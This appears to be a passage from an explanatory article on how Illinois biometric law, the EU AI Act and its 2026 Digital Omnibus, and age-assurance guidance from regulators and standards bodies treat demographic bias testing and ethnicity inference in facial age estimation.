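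The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act doesn't treat race or sex as biometric identifiers, so it doesn't cover the race and sex labels in a test set, but it may cover the face scans. A developer can get releases from volunteers fairly easily, whereas a website has to get one from every visitor in Illinois whose face it scans.

### The EU AI Act: a ban and a list of high-risk uses

The EU's AI Act of 2024 defines biometric data more broadly than the GDPR does. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) explain that the Act deliberately omits the GDPR's wording about unique identification because it also covers systems that classify people. The data an age estimator uses can therefore count as biometric under the AI Act even if it doesn't under the GDPR.

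The Act defines a *biometric categorisation system* as one that assigns people to categories based on their biometric data. Recital 16 gives sex and age as examples. The Act makes an exception for a feature that is ancillary to another commercial service and strictly necessary for objective technical reasons. An operator might claim that inferring ethnicity is ancillary to checking age, but would struggle to show that it is strictly necessary when the developer could retrain the model instead.

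Article 5(1)(g) of the EU AI Act bans systems that categorise individuals from their biometric data to infer their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and companies that breach it can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. An age check that sorted each customer as Asian, Black, Indian or White before correcting the estimate would very probably breach the ban, which has no exception for good motives.

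The ban doesn't cover the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices recognise that developers may label images to make sure that a dataset represents all demographic groups equally. A developer can therefore sort test images by race to look for a gap between groups, but the ban still prevents an operator from sorting customers by race to correct it. The list of attributes covered by the ban doesn't include sex or age.

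Annex III of the Act lists *high-risk* uses, which are lawful but subject to strict duties. One is biometric categorisation by "sensitive or protected attributes". Sex and age are protected attributes in discrimination law, so the phrase could have covered every age estimator. Guest and colleagues considered this an open question in 2025. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 link the phrase to the special categories in Article 9 of the GDPR. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the guidelines confirm that assigning an age or gender to a customer for age assurance is not high-risk. Categorising people by ethnic origin is high-risk, according to *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a summary by another law firm, SRD Rechtsanwälte.

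An ordinary age estimator is not subject to the high-risk duties, but adding an ethnicity classifier would bring the system under either those duties or the ban. Which one applies could depend on whether the classifier infers "race" or "ethnic origin". That distinction is thin, and a company that misjudges it risks a fine of up to 7 percent of its turnover. The draft may also change, since the software company Secure Privacy reports that the Commission took comments until 23 July 2026 and plans to adopt the final version by the end of the year.

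Age estimation at an EU border could also be high-risk because Annex III lists systems that help authorities examine asylum applications. The Act exempts systems that only do preparatory work, but under the draft guidelines this exemption does not cover any system meant to produce a specific recommendation or evaluation of a case. An authority therefore could not avoid the duties for high-risk systems just by calling its age estimator an "assistive tool".

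Under the EU AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must examine their data for bias and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce it. Where appropriate, they must also tell users how well the system performs on particular groups. The Act doesn't require equal error rates or calibration, and it sets no limit on how much performance can differ between groups.

### What the Omnibus changed

Until 2026, Article 10(5) of the AI Act allowed providers of high-risk systems to process special category data to detect and correct bias. This was of little use for age checks, most of which are probably not high-risk. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026. It replaces Article 10(5) with a broader permission in a new Article 4a.

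The new article extends the permission to providers and deployers of other AI systems, and to deployers of high-risk ones. A *deployer* is an organisation that uses a system, such as a website with an age check. Deployers may now process ethnicity data if this is strictly necessary to detect or correct bias that could lead to unlawful discrimination, harm fundamental rights or endanger health and safety. For example, a shop could test a product on pictures from its own cameras instead of relying on the developer's selfies, though Article 4a doesn't require this.

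Everyone who uses the permission has to meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be good enough.
- There are technical limits on reusing the data, and up-to-date security and privacy measures such as pseudonymisation.
- Only authorised people have access, under strict and documented controls.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
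- Its records explain why it needed special category data and why other data would not do.

These conditions suit a time-limited test. The ban on access by others may complicate independent testing for bias, because a developer can't simply give labelled pictures to an outside laboratory, which may have to collect its own.

Live correction does not fit these conditions well. An operator who infers every customer's ethnicity would be relying thousands of times a day on a permission meant for exceptional cases, and would have to show that no less intrusive method could correct the bias. The permission in Article 4a also concerns only data protection. It does not lift the ban on inferring race in Article 5, or make it lawful under discrimination law to treat customers differently by race.

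In January 2026, the EU's data protection bodies recommended that processing under the wider permission remain strictly necessary and clearly limited, according to the National Law Review. The final text requires strict necessity for everyone, but the digital rights network EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) still lists the handling of special category data among the safeguards that the Omnibus weakens or complicates. The wording of the conditions gives some reassurance, but the permission now covers far more organisations, many of which have little experience of protecting such data.

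Article 4a belongs to a chapter of the AI Act that has applied since 2 February 2025, and Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, gives the same date for the extended permission. A company that used ethnicity data in 2025 without any other legal ground would be unwise to rely on a permission that lawmakers adopted a year later.

The Omnibus also postponed the duties for high-risk systems, but not the ban on inferring race. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in Annex III, such as categorisation by ethnic origin, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I. Systems already in use by then are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

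The table compares testing with live use under EU law.

| Attribute and use | GDPR | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, in a test set | Ordinary personal data | Outside the ban and the high-risk list |
| Sex, inferred for each customer | Ordinary personal data | Not high-risk, on the draft guidelines |
| Ethnicity, in a test set | Special category, usable with consent or under Article 4a | Labelling a lawful dataset is outside the ban |
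| Ethnicity, inferred for each customer | Special category, and free consent is hard to obtain | Banned if it infers race, otherwise high-risk on the draft guidelines |

### Fairness requirements for age checks

Regulators and standards bodies also publish requirements written specifically for age checks. Most include fairness, but few say how to measure it.

| Rule or standard | What it asks for | Does it set a number? |
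|---|---|---|
| Ofcom's guidance on highly effective age assurance | Fairness, meaning little bias and few discriminatory outcomes | No |
| The ICO's opinion on age assurance | Fair processing, statistical accuracy and no unlawful discrimination | No |
| Australian eSafety guidance on the social media age limit | Methods that are accessible, inclusive and fair | No |
| ISO/IEC 27566-1 | A framework of characteristics, including performance and acceptability | No required level |
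| IEEE 2089.1 | Accuracy that rises with the level of confidence | For accuracy |

Ofcom requires age checks to be technically accurate, robust, reliable and fair. To meet the fairness criterion, it expects providers to train and test AI-based methods on data that reflect the diversity of their users. This requirement applies to the data, and diverse data don't guarantee equal error rates across groups. In its 2025 guidance, Ofcom decided not to set a numerical threshold even for overall accuracy.

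The ICO bases its opinion on the UK GDPR's general duty to process data fairly. A site whose software kept misjudging the ages of one ethnic group could breach that duty, but the opinion doesn't specify how large the disparity would have to be. Australia's eSafety Commissioner, who enforces a minimum age of 16 for social media accounts, gives platforms similar freedom to choose their methods. The European Commission's draft guidelines on protecting minors online, which Guest and colleagues describe, also ask for non-discrimination, along with accuracy, reliability, robustness and non-intrusiveness.

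Of the two technical standards, ISO/IEC 27566-1 (2025) provides a common framework and leaves adopters to set the required performance. IEEE 2089.1 (2024) goes further by grading age checks into levels of confidence. But a limit on overall errors doesn't protect every group. A check that meets a 1 percent limit could still let through 8 percent of the minors in a group that makes up a twelfth of those tested, if the rate for everyone else was 0.3 percent. Testers who work with these standards also compare groups directly, using a form of equal error rates called "outcome error parity".

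None of the five requires calibration within groups, partly because a laboratory can't certify the probabilities without knowing each operator's age mix.

Regulators could set a numerical limit on error rates. Marshalkin reports that NIST's digital identity guidelines do this for face matching by requiring that no demographic group's error rate be more than 25 percent worse than the overall rate. The older Cognitec algorithm accepted 2.7 percent of 17-year-olds on average at a challenge age of 25, so a similar rule would allow at most 3.4 percent in any group. The algorithm accepted 8 percent of East African girls and would clearly have failed.

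Under a purely relative limit, however, a system could move further from compliance while letting through fewer children. In the earlier example of two groups, one with estimates two years too old, raising the challenge age from 18 to 24 reduces the number of that group's children let through to about one sixtieth. But if the groups are equally large, that group's rate goes from 41 percent above the average to 84 percent above it. A regulator that wanted a numerical limit would need to combine the relative limit with a ceiling on the rate itself, or exempt gaps below a certain size.
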